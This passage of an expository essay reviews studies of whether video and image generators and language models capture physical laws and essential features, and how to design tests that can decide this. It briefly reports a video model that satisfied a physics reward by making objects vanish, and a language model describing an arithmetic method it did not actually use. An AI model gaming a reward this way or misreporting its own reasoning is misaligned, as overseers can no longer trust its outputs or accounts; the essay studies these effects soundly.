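*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) applied both calculations from the worked example to six video generators. In the single-ball test, each model generated 75 different drops, each from a picture of a ball between 0.5 and 4 m above the ground. In the two-ball test, two identical balls started to fall together from different heights. When the lower ball lands, the higher one should have fallen the same distance. The last column of the table gives the average number of extra frames, at 24 frames per second, that the higher ball needed to fall that distance. The correct value is zero, and a negative number means that the higher ball fell too fast.

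| Model | Mean gravity (m/s²) | Median gravity (m/s²) | Lag of higher ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.71 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.22 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | – |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.77 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.22 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.03 |

Most of the balls fell roughly as they would on the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 m/s². Adding the height, the ball's size and the camera's position to the prompt did not help consistently, and Veo 3's mean decreased to 1.63 m/s².

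Much of this could be slow motion, which is common in the videos that people share. To check, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used 30 of the drops to estimate a playback correction for each model and applied it to the other 45. The mean accelerations rose to between 9.4 and 13.9 m/s², but individual falls still varied widely, with Veo 3's corrected values ranging from 1.3 to 29.1 m/s². Slow motion could explain a low average but not this spread, unless the playback speed changed from one video to the next.

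The two-ball test rules out even that explanation, because both balls are timed by the same clock. Veo 3's higher ball was late by more than a quarter of a second on average. The researchers also say that larger models do worse. This is true of the two Cosmos models, but the evidence for Wan is mixed, because the larger model's lag is closer to zero.

### Requests for a different gravity

A better test is to ask for an unusual value, as with the clock at 4:25. Here that means asking for a different gravity and checking whether the motion changes with it. Unlike the image prompts about ice denser than water, this test doesn't require changing a physical law, since gravity is weaker on the Moon.

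In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three older open video models. Each model received a picture of a simple scene, such as a disc about to fall, and a prompt describing the physical conditions. The prompts varied six quantities, including gravity, friction and bounciness. A program tracked the object and calculated the value its motion implied. To validate the method, they ran it on correct simulated videos, where the measured values rose with the true ones at a slope of 1.0001.

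The gravity slopes for the three models were −0.015, 0.070 and −0.025, so requesting stronger gravity made almost no difference on average. In CogVideoX's videos, gravity depended mainly on the seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a video starts. With one seed, the ball fell at about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15. With another, it fell at about 7.1. The average of the two, 9.25, is close to Earth's gravity, but neither seed produced that value or followed the request.

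The evidence is uneven, partly because many clips contained no motion that the program could fit. Only 20% of LTX-Video's falls were usable within the ordinary range of gravity, compared with 80% of CogVideoX's. Of the three slopes, only LTX-Video's was precise enough to rule out even a small response to the request. The scenes were also very plain, unlike most of the models' training data.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models, several of them much newer, on more natural scenes with household objects. The prompts specified gravity, friction or speed in 100 cases, each worded four ways, which gave 4,000 videos across the ten models. To measure the gravity in a video, the researchers simulated the scene with different values of gravity and chose the value that best matched the motion.

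Prompts that requested stronger gravity did not reliably produce videos with stronger measured gravity. After a correction for chance, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct simulated videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest errors for gravity and friction, but when one prompt specified the Moon's gravity, the objects in its video moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s².

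The most useful part of this benchmark is a set of 51 pairs of videos in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a slow book leaves a can on the table, while a faster book tips it onto a shelf. A model that produced the same outcome for both videos in every pair would get 50% of the individual videos right but no complete pairs.

For conditions close to such a reversal, MiniMax-H3 produced the correct outcome 67% of the time with one style of prompt and 70% with another, but it got both halves of a pair right only 23% and 19% of the time. The best model on pairs, a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, got 31% and 42% of them right. Some of the prompts even described the expected outcome.

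The percentages are approximate because a vision-language model judged the events, with help from a tracking program. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with people 79% of the time. The judge's errors would lower a good model's paired score, since both verdicts have to be right. They cannot easily explain the gravity results, which did not depend on that judge.

### A lamp in an earthquake

More encouraging results come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They began with six video models, none of which could make a hanging object swing normally. They fine-tuned each on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, with the ceiling's movement as an input. The training objective rewarded only reproducing the videos and had no term for obeying the equation of motion.

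To test whether the models were reproducing memorized videos, the researchers changed the shaking halfway through a 12-second sequence. They halved it, stopped it or switched it to something else, producing 63 altered versions of 24 new cases. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of the 63 versions, four other models did so in 53 to 63, and the sixth, SANA-Video, did so in only 27.

The study then tested three features of the swing, each harder to learn from the training videos than the last.

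- The lamp should swing most strongly when the ceiling moves at the lamp's natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
- The lamp should stay on a circle around the point where it hangs. Five models reproduced this.
- Wide swings should take slightly longer than narrow ones. For a swing that starts at angle θ₀ (in radians), the period is T = T<sub>n</sub>(1 + θ₀²/16 + …), where T<sub>n</sub> is the period of a very small swing.

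According to the full pendulum formula, a swing from 60° takes 7.1% longer than one from 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five models reproduced it when given two seconds of earlier motion.

When the models started from a single picture of a lamp at 60°, without that earlier motion, only Wan reproduced the effect, with three of four seeds. Hunyuan's lamp stayed frozen in the air. A tester who used only still pictures would have concluded that Hunyuan had not learned how a pendulum swings, although it could continue a swing correctly when given one already under way. This is a reason to be cautious about what a failure means in all the studies that start from a single frame.

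The success is narrow, because the models trained on thousands of examples of one kind of system, seen from one side against a black background. The result shows that ordinary training can teach a video model a good deal about a physical relation if the examples display that relation clearly.

### Realism and accuracy

Several of these studies also checked whether the most realistic videos were the most physically accurate. For Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. It identified Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 74.8% for the next most convincing model. Sora also had the lowest physics score. Across all eight model versions, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated. But with only eight data points, a correlation would have to exceed about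 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

Automatic plausibility ratings can be almost useless. Khanbayov and Kurban had a vision-language model rate 630 clips from 1 to 5, and its ratings had almost no relation to how well the motion fitted a physical law. The model gave a 5 to a clip whose motion had dissolved into noise and a 1 to a clip of a clean fall. The study used only one fairly small model with one prompt, so a stronger model might do better.

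Standard measures of similarity have a different weakness. They can reward a realistic appearance, which is poor evidence that a model has captured the motion. In *PhysResponse*, simply repeating the first frame scored better than all ten models on two common measures of visual similarity, because a motionless object in the right setting matches most of the pixels. In the lamp study, Cosmos and Hunyuan matched the lamp's appearance more closely than Wan but made larger errors in its motion.

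### Training on physics

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried to correct gravity in Wan 5B by adding a small set of adjustable numbers and training only these on 100 simulated videos of a single falling ball. The mean gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The average lag in the two-ball test shrank from −4.22 frames to −0.95, although no training video showed two balls. The model also improved on real videos of falling objects. Individual falls still ranged from 1.2 to 16.6 m/s², so the correction was far from complete.

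Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, rewarded a model directly for obeying a law. They started with Open-Sora, fine-tuned it on 50,000 simulated videos of falling, thrown and sliding objects, and then trained it further with two rewards. The first penalises changes in acceleration. If φ<sub>t</sub> is the movement between frame t and the next, the penalty is

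‖φ<sub>t+1</sub> − 2φ<sub>t</sub> + φ<sub>t−1</sub>‖².

This is zero for any constant acceleration, so a ball that falls at 2 m/s² satisfies it as well as one that falls at 9.81 m/s². An empty scene satisfies it too, and when trained with this reward alone, the model learned to make objects vanish. That version had the lowest acceleration error of all those tested, 2.53 compared with 3.32 before the extra training.

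The second reward prevents this by keeping the features of each frame similar to those of a correct simulated video. Le and colleagues call it mass conservation, though it measures appearance rather than mass. With both rewards, five measures of visual and physical accuracy improved by 9.75% on average, and by 8.60% for heights, speeds and slopes outside the training range. But the model still did much worse outside that range, with an acceleration error of 5.16, compared with 3.04 within it.

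Other physics training has had mixed effects. PhysRVG, a further-trained version of a smaller Wan model, had lower friction errors than the original in *PhysResponse* but higher errors for gravity and speed. Its objects barely moved, and it got none of the paired outcomes right. The same study reports that fine-tuning on its 72,000 simulated videos, which systematically vary gravity, friction and speed, reduced errors even for types of interaction excluded from training. Such training shows a model what happens when one condition changes, whereas a reward for constant acceleration does not specify how strong gravity should be.

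## What lies behind the outputs

Two systems can produce identical outputs by different means, and no test of their outputs will then tell them apart. A small example is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. Let R(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Both of these formulas give |x| exactly, for every x:

- y = k·[R(x) + R(−x)], with k = 1
- y = a·R(x) + b·R(−x), with a = b = 1

Changing k to 2 makes both arms of the V steeper and keeps the graph symmetric, but changing a to 2 makes only the right arm steeper. The formula with k always gives a symmetric graph, while the formula with a and b gives one here only because the two numbers happen to be equal.

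*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two internal representations can match on everything observed but differ once someone intervenes. This may have happened with the transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly but could not readily use a law of gravitation. The possibility matters for essential features because a model asked for a new instance must change some things and keep others fixed.

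### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of neural networks whose outputs look the same. Each network draws a single picture. It receives each pixel's horizontal and vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs a colour for that pixel. Each unit inside the network also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display the unit's values as a picture.

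One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each generated by a network, and picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then changed the parents' networks at random, sometimes adding units or connections, to make the next generation. Visitors had no set target and could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

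To make the second network, the researchers rewrote the evolved one in the layered form that suits standard training, without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The skull it produces looks identical to the original.

The hidden units of the two networks produce very different pictures. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. The network has only 24 distinct patterns, and some units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's units show a patchwork of irregular shapes and fine ripples, and the left and right halves of its pictures do not match until the output layer, after 12 layers of computation.

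Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. One weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the picture orderly. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the whole skull and nearly always breaks the symmetry in a meaningless way.

A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple, weights that change the fruit's size also change its stem.

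The researchers call the trained networks' organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, change together. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. The formula with a and b is fractured but not entangled, since changing a has no effect on the left arm.

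### What the skulls can establish

A network can spread one feature over many units, so the network trained to produce the skull might be well organised even if its single units don't show it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recombined the units' values into their main directions of variation, but the patterns looked only slightly more orderly. Changing many weights at once in random directions still produced meaningless distortions. Networks that used only R, the standard function in such networks, also had disorganised units. The researchers illustrated the weight changes that showed both networks most favourably, and published the full set.

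The difference between these networks is therefore convincing, even though the researchers judged it by eye, but its cause is less clear. Picbreeder's visitors chose among randomly altered networks, so a network whose alterations looked good was more likely to have descendants. Changing a single weight is a smaller version of the alterations the website made for generations. Nobody selected the trained copy for how its alterations looked, and a single picture of a skull contains no information about how mouths open.

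Kumar and colleagues are surprised that the evolved networks became so well organised without many varied examples. But the visitors had seen thousands of faces, and their choices may have supplied the information that varied examples would have provided. This explanation fits an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, without visitors, and produced larger networks than the originals. That result also suggests that the fixed target matters more than the training algorithm.

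These networks are tiny and cannot be prompted for a different skull. Kumar and colleagues compare each pixel to one request to a language model, and the whole picture to everything the model can do. By this analogy, the trained skull network answers every possible request correctly, and any problems appear only when someone tries to build on it.

The researchers present the extension to large models as a hypothesis, supported by a few small behavioural tests. In 2025, GPT-4o drew a man's hand with an extra thumb in all three attempts, but failed all three times to draw an ape's hand with one. They infer that the model has separate procedures for the two hands. However, a single shared procedure could also produce this result if the model drew apes' hands less reliably even without an extra thumb. Asking it for an ordinary ape's hand would help to distinguish these explanations.

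In another test, GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may still be fractured inside, since the trained skull also looks perfect. That is fair, but it means failures count for the hypothesis while successes don't count against it, so refuting it would require evidence from inside large models.

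*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is more optimistic about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In its theory, one reason a network might represent independent things separately is that this takes far fewer dimensions. Tracking ten independent parts with two states each takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dimensions in a joint representation, but only 10 in separate ones. The full reduction is possible only when the parts are independent, and the two hands of a clock are not.

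### Later tests on small networks

Standard training can sometimes produce better-organised networks than the one that copied the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its other weights and trained it again. Many of its units then showed symmetric patterns, but the network never recovered the original's full organisation. They also started with a densely connected network, repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, and retrained the rest. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns more regular. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make the patterns more regular.

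The number of layers also mattered. Do and colleagues varied it by up to three in either direction and found that each picture had its own best depth. They measured organisation with a score,

number of weights that pass ÷ number of non-zero weights,

where a weight passes if a vision-language model still recognises the skull after someone changes that weight. This is a measure of robustness more than of useful variation. A weight that does nothing would pass, and so would one that opens the mouth.

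*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with a vision-language model, which bred a cruder skull. The researchers looked at the weight changes that affected the skull most and called the result promising. If it holds up, the process may not need human visitors, but the model had learned from many pictures of faces. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) instead tries to encourage this organisation during ordinary training by adding a score based on the regular patterns inside Picbreeder networks.

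Lehman and Stanley (2026), two members of the original team, tested whether the internal difference affects later learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, they compared networks trained from scratch with networks built by hand to treat both arms of the V alike.

1. Both kinds of network start by drawing the same V.
2. The researchers train each one further on the right arm alone, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one.
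3. They repeat this many times and then check the left arm, which they have left out of the further training.

The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better. In a similar experiment with pictures, the evolved networks also forgot much less than their trained copies. So networks with the same outputs can behave differently after further training.

This comparison favours the unified networks because Lehman and Stanley chose new targets that suited them, such as a slightly different slope. A large jump in slope could break the symmetry even in a hand-built network. The researchers also note that between −1 and 1, the V could equally be part of a triangular wave that repeats forever. A network organised around the wave would vary in different ways, and the data would not rule it out. The best organisation may depend on what the experimenter has in mind, just as the features a clock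 must keep depend on what someone takes a clock to be.

### Abilities that a request does not reach

Failures can also be misleading. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They left out small blue circles, but asked the models for them at intervals during training and used a classifier to judge the colour and size of the results.

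At first, the models drew something close to one of the trained combinations. Which one it was depended on whether colour or size made the greater difference to the training pictures. The researchers measure this difference as

σ<sub>i</sub> = |∂G(z)/∂z<sub>i</sub>|,

where z is a list of features such as colour and size, and G turns the list into a picture. A feature with a large σ changes the picture a great deal, and the models learned such features sooner. With a stronger contrast between red and blue, for example, they learned colour faster. This has nothing to do with which features are essential. If it also applies to clocks, a model would learn the colour of a dial long before the correct offset of the hour hand, which affects only a few pixels.

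The models could draw small blue circles well before they did so on request. Park and colleagues obtained these images earlier in training by altering values inside the models.

A failed request therefore need not show that a model lacks an ability. Similarly, the video models could continue a pendulum's swing but could not start one correctly from a still picture, and the image model drew the right times only after Cazzaniga attached a drawing. But an internal intervention, like that drawing, can supply part of the answer. Park and colleagues count a model as having a capability however someone elicits it. This definition needs some limit, because a sufficiently elaborate intervention could presumably make a model produce almost any picture. Their evidence is persuasive to the extent that the interventions were simple and systematic. They describe the extension of their findings to generative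 models in general as a hypothesis.

### Shape and texture

Another way to study what an image generator has learned is to make it classify pictures. In 2023, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* did this with Imagen and other models. A program adds noise to a picture, and the model estimates the noise once for each possible label, using the label as its prompt. The program chooses the label whose estimates are most accurate on average.

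The most informative pictures combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. When Imagen's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 99% of the time.

Imagen, then, relies more on outline than on surface when the two conflict. Ordinary pictures could not have shown this, because their outlines and surfaces agree. But outline and surface are both typical features of cats, and neither is essential if cats are defined by ancestry. Reliance on shape is also weak evidence that a model captures how parts relate, since a clock with uncoupled hands still has the outline of a clock.

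The method may contribute to the result, because noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes. Even if Imagen recognises a cat with an elephant's skin, it may not be able to draw one on request.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a language model for the rule behind its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

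The models had to return both the rule and the finished grid. The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit them. Four people who classified the same 192 rules agreed on 85% of them on average.

In one puzzle, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the middle colour. The models received the colours as digits, which the designers meant as arbitrary labels. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it ignored the colours' positions in the row.

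The table shows results for models that could also run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, from digits | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from pictures | Intended rules, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw pictures, got 73% of the grids right. They gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 7% of their correct answers, or 9% excluding the many answers whose rule was missing or too unclear to classify.

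o3 matched people's accuracy on digits but gave the intended rule less often than they did. With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they misread the size of the grid or the position of objects. Counting correct grids overstated how well the models found the intended rules with digits and understated it with pictures.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people who see colours cannot sort them by digit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digits. Even with pictures, 30% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. These rules often relied on a feature that happened to go with the right answer in the examples. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, for instance, Claude used digits and identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the least of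 its bounding box. This rule fails if the bottom shape fills more of its box than another shape does.

All three models are more than a year old. The researchers also gave the newer GPT-5.2 the public puzzles from two related benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "#". Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. A solver that had found the intended rules should do equally well with symbols. But some of the drop may have another cause, such as the model having more trouble reading rows of punctuation.

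### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model could find an answer one way and then write down a rule that fits it. Beger and colleagues checked each stated rule against the grid that came with it. The two matched in 92–98% of cases across the three models.

A match between a correct grid and its stated rule is weaker evidence of a connection between them than it looks, because any rule that leads to the correct grid will match it, whatever process produced the two. Wrong grids are more informative. About a quarter of o3's grids were wrong when it worked from digits, but only 2% of all its grids failed to match their stated rules, so at least nine tenths of the wrong grids followed from those rules. This is good evidence that rule and answer are closely connected, though the model may still have worked out the grid first and described it afterwards.

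The rules also varied from run to run. When each model received the same 48 puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54–56% of cases. An unintended rule in one run therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the intended concept, since the next run may produce a rule that uses it.

A model can be wrong about how it does arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which a version of Claude added 36 and 59. It combined several partial calculations, including a rough estimate of the total. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, with a carried 1. That method is a correct way to add, and the model had presumably learned to describe it from texts about arithmetic, much as models can learn to define a haiku without being able to apply the definition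 reliably.

In the puzzle about the middle colour, the intended rule and Claude's stated rule gave the same grid, so the answer does not show which rule Claude used. The two rules differ on the row 5, 3, 8, where the middle colour is 3 but the second smallest digit is 5. An answer of 5 would be good evidence that Claude had used the rule it stated.

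## Designing a test that can decide the question

Suppose someone asks a model to draw clocks showing unusual times, in unusual materials and styles, and it draws working clocks. Concluding from this that the model has captured what makes something a clock requires four premises.

1. The outputs are valid.
2. The outputs are new.
3. The incidental features really did change.
4. A model that relied on those features would have failed.

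Even if all four are true, they imply only that the model did not rely on the features the tester changed. It could have relied on other incidental features, so the argument must also assume that none of these could explain the success. A finite test can make that assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

A more useful question is therefore how strongly a pass supports the conclusion. Suppose a model that has captured the coupling between the hands would pass 90% of the time, and one that has not would pass 5% of the time. A pass then favours the conclusion by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. If a model without the coupling could pass 60% of the time in some other way, the factor would be only 1.5. Most objections to a successful test are reasons to think the 5% figure is too low.

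### How a pass can mislead

The tester's list of essential features may be wrong, so an output that meets the criterion may not be valid. A criterion that requires a dial and two hands but omits the coupling between the hands would accept hands in random positions. One that requires numerals would reject good clocks. Testers can guard against such mistakes by trying the criterion on real clocks and on near misses, such as a clock at 4:25 whose hour hand points exactly at the 4. This can reveal errors in the list, but it can't settle whether a digital clock is a clock.

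An output may also be less new than it looks. Once a tester publishes a prompt, developers can add pictures of that scene to the training data, deliberately or by collecting web pages that discuss it. Even if the model's picture doesn't copy any one of them, the scene is no longer unusual for that model.

Changing a feature in the request doesn't always change it in the picture. A model asked for a stone clock at 4:25 may draw a metal one at 10:10, which is a valid clock but can't be used to judge whether the model can draw unusual settings. The change can also be too small to be a useful test. At 1:50, the hour hand should be at 55° and the minute hand at 300°. If a model drew its usual 10:10 clock but swapped the lengths of the hands, the hour hand would be at 60° and the minute hand at 305°, and the picture would pass a test that allowed errors of up to 6°.

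Some prompts state the essential feature that the test is meant to check. A prompt for a clock face with the hour hand at 132.5° and the minute hand at 150° tests only whether the model can follow directions, because the person who wrote it has already worked out how the hour hand's position depends on the minutes. The prompt should give the time, 4:25, and leave the angles to the model. Similarly, "a haiku about a tax return" is a better test than a prompt that also gives the number of syllables in each line.

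Even a valid, new output in a changed setting is weak evidence if a shortcut would have produced it too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, an older language model. When classifying whether a second sentence followed from a first, BERT relied partly on whether all the words of the second appeared in the first. This shortcut correctly predicts that "the waiter left" follows from "the chef and the waiter left", but it also wrongly predicts that "the waiter thanked the chef" follows from "the chef thanked the waiter". A test needs cases like the second, where the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers.

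The number of settings tested also limits what a tester can conclude. If a tester draws eight settings at random from a large range and the model succeeds in all of them, it could still fail in up to 31% of the range (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/8</sup>). Reducing that limit to 5% would take 59 settings without a failure. Even these limits are optimistic, because the settings a tester thinks of are not a random sample.

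### A bet on five prompts

A well-known bet about image models depended on how much success with a published list of prompts can establish. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would master compositionality by June 2025. Compositionality here means combining the parts of a scene as the prompt describes. Vitor thought truly solving this might be as hard as building human-level AI.

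*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms of a bet on five image prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. The best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

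| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Raters at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander announced victory after three months but withdrew the claim when Surge's raters disagreed. They objected, for example, that the llama had no clear bell on its tail and that the basketball was more orange than red. Both sides had agreed on the prompts in advance, but people could still disagree about whether an image was "correct in every detail."

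The terms were also lenient. A model that got only one picture in ten right would produce at least one correct picture in ten attempts 65% of the time, and would meet them 77% of the time. Alexander reports that GPT-4o's winning pictures were all first attempts, which is much better than the bet required. A model that got half its pictures right would get all five prompts right on the first attempt only 3% of the time.

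In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He argues that developers can patch any known problem with extra training data, so success on a list that has been public for three years is weak evidence of a general ability. He adds that many different mechanisms could produce the same output. GPT-4o then failed four times in a row when he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

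Marcus gives no evidence that OpenAI trained on Alexander's prompts, and his own prompt can't show the effect of publication because it is much harder than Alexander's. If a model drew each character correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole scene right only 33% of the time and would have a 20% chance of failing four times in a row. GPT-4o's rate was probably lower, since its first picture contained three mistakes. A fairer comparison would use new prompts as difficult as Alexander's, such as an oil painting of a baker in a harbour looking at a dog wearing a bowler hat. A model that had only learned the published scenes would do clearly worse on the new prompts than on the published ones.

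Alexander's result shows that image models improved much faster than Vitor expected, but it doesn't establish mastery. Alexander also reports that GPT-4o failed a longer prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. Marcus's counterexamples refute the claim that GPT-4o could combine any parts on request, but they don't measure how often it failed or explain why. Marcus predicts that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

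### Naming a test years ahead

Sceptics could try to avoid this kind of dispute by specifying a better test in advance, but that is difficult. TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, doubts that artificial general intelligence is likely to arrive very soon. One reason is what TsviBT calls a "broken inference". If a person speaks sensibly about an area of abstract mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise its structures in a new context and could modify them. TsviBT argues that this inference fails for language models because developers optimise them for short, clearly scorable tasks with many examples. This resembles the point about keystone sets, that an exam designed for people may not work for models.

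A reader asked for something specific that language models would not be able to do soon. TsviBT answered that the models would not soon understand things deeply enough to find new analogies or instances of them, revise an idea of them under new constraints, or work out what new evidence implies. But TsviBT said that having to name a specific test "seems frustrating", because a system might pass any particular one for uninteresting reasons. When a reader proposed inventing a useful mathematical definition as a test, TsviBT replied that a short program could print a long list of definitions by combining known properties, and that some would probably be new and useful.

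TsviBT suggested training a model on text with everything related to angular momentum removed, then giving it some examples and seeing whether it could answer questions about angular momentum. Another reader later predicted that a reasoning model would notice the recurring quantity **r** × **p** (position crossed with momentum) and pass. TsviBT then conceded that the test was underspecified. It was unclear whether the tester should also remove the cross product, which mathematicians developed explicitly only after much of the work on angular momentum. The test uses a held-out combination on the scale of a whole concept, and it is hard to decide where that concept ends.

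The complaint is a reasonable objection to any single test named years ahead. Someone may satisfy the test's wording but miss its point, and a critic who then rejects the result will seem to be changing the standard. But if critics never commit to anything, they can dismiss every success afterwards. A compromise is to commit to a procedure instead of a particular task. The tester publishes the criterion of validity and the rules for choosing categories and settings, but keeps the prompts secret until the models have answered. This also addresses Marcus's objection to fixed lists.

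Fresh prompts also help with a disagreement in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later dialogue between the same author and Abram Demski. Demski reports an argument that developers may fix each shortcoming someone names while others remain that nobody has named, and replies that developers can keep trying until they have fixed enough of them. A tester can tell a patch from a general improvement by drawing new prompts after each repair. If the failure rate on new prompts stays the same, the developers have probably fixed only the named case.

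### Failures that show too little

Alexander suspects GPT-4o failed his longer prompt for much the same reason that a person forgets part of a long instruction after hearing it once. He admits he can't prove this, and that the model, unlike the person, can access the whole prompt throughout. But if he is right, the failure would be weak evidence about whether the model can combine parts correctly.

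His suggestion relies on a distinction between competence and performance, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Noam Chomsky. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A single pass or failure therefore cannot settle whether the capacity is present. For example, a language model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a question in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the correct continuation than to the wrong one.

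Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always means missing competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) summarises their view that failures can also have other causes, including extra task demands, limits on computation and interference between processes inside the model. The paper discusses the well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The mistake would then reflect how the model receives the word more than its ability to count.

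The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that it doesn't apply to current language models in the way it applies to people. People struggle with sentences like "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and the usual explanation is limited working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles them. That may be true of those sentences, but extra computation clearly helps on other tasks. For example, a version of BAGEL drew the consequences of changed laws better after reasoning in words.

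The objection does suggest a good rule. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle rather than missing competence should predict what would happen without the obstacle. The table applies this rule to a clock with its hands in the wrong place.

| Suggested cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor rendering | Ask for a plain line drawing of the clock | The hands are now right |
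| Misread request | Word the time in several ways | Some wordings work much better |
| Difficulty with stone or woodcuts | Ask for other objects in stone or as woodcuts | Those pictures are also poor |
| A task that people fail too | Give people the same task | People make similar mistakes |

The comparison with people has to be fair. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people in experiments often get instructions, practice and attention checks, while a model gets a single prompt. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related mistake, judging models by an inflated idea of human ability, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". A critic makes this mistake by demanding nearly perfect accuracy from a model while overlooking people's errors, and can correct it by measuring how often people succeed.

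In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general competence, and cites failures on deliberately difficult examples as evidence that language models lack robust competence in many tasks. He is right to be cautious about the scores, but the failures require the same caution, because the wording or format of a difficult example may cause a model to fail.

### Looking for striking failures

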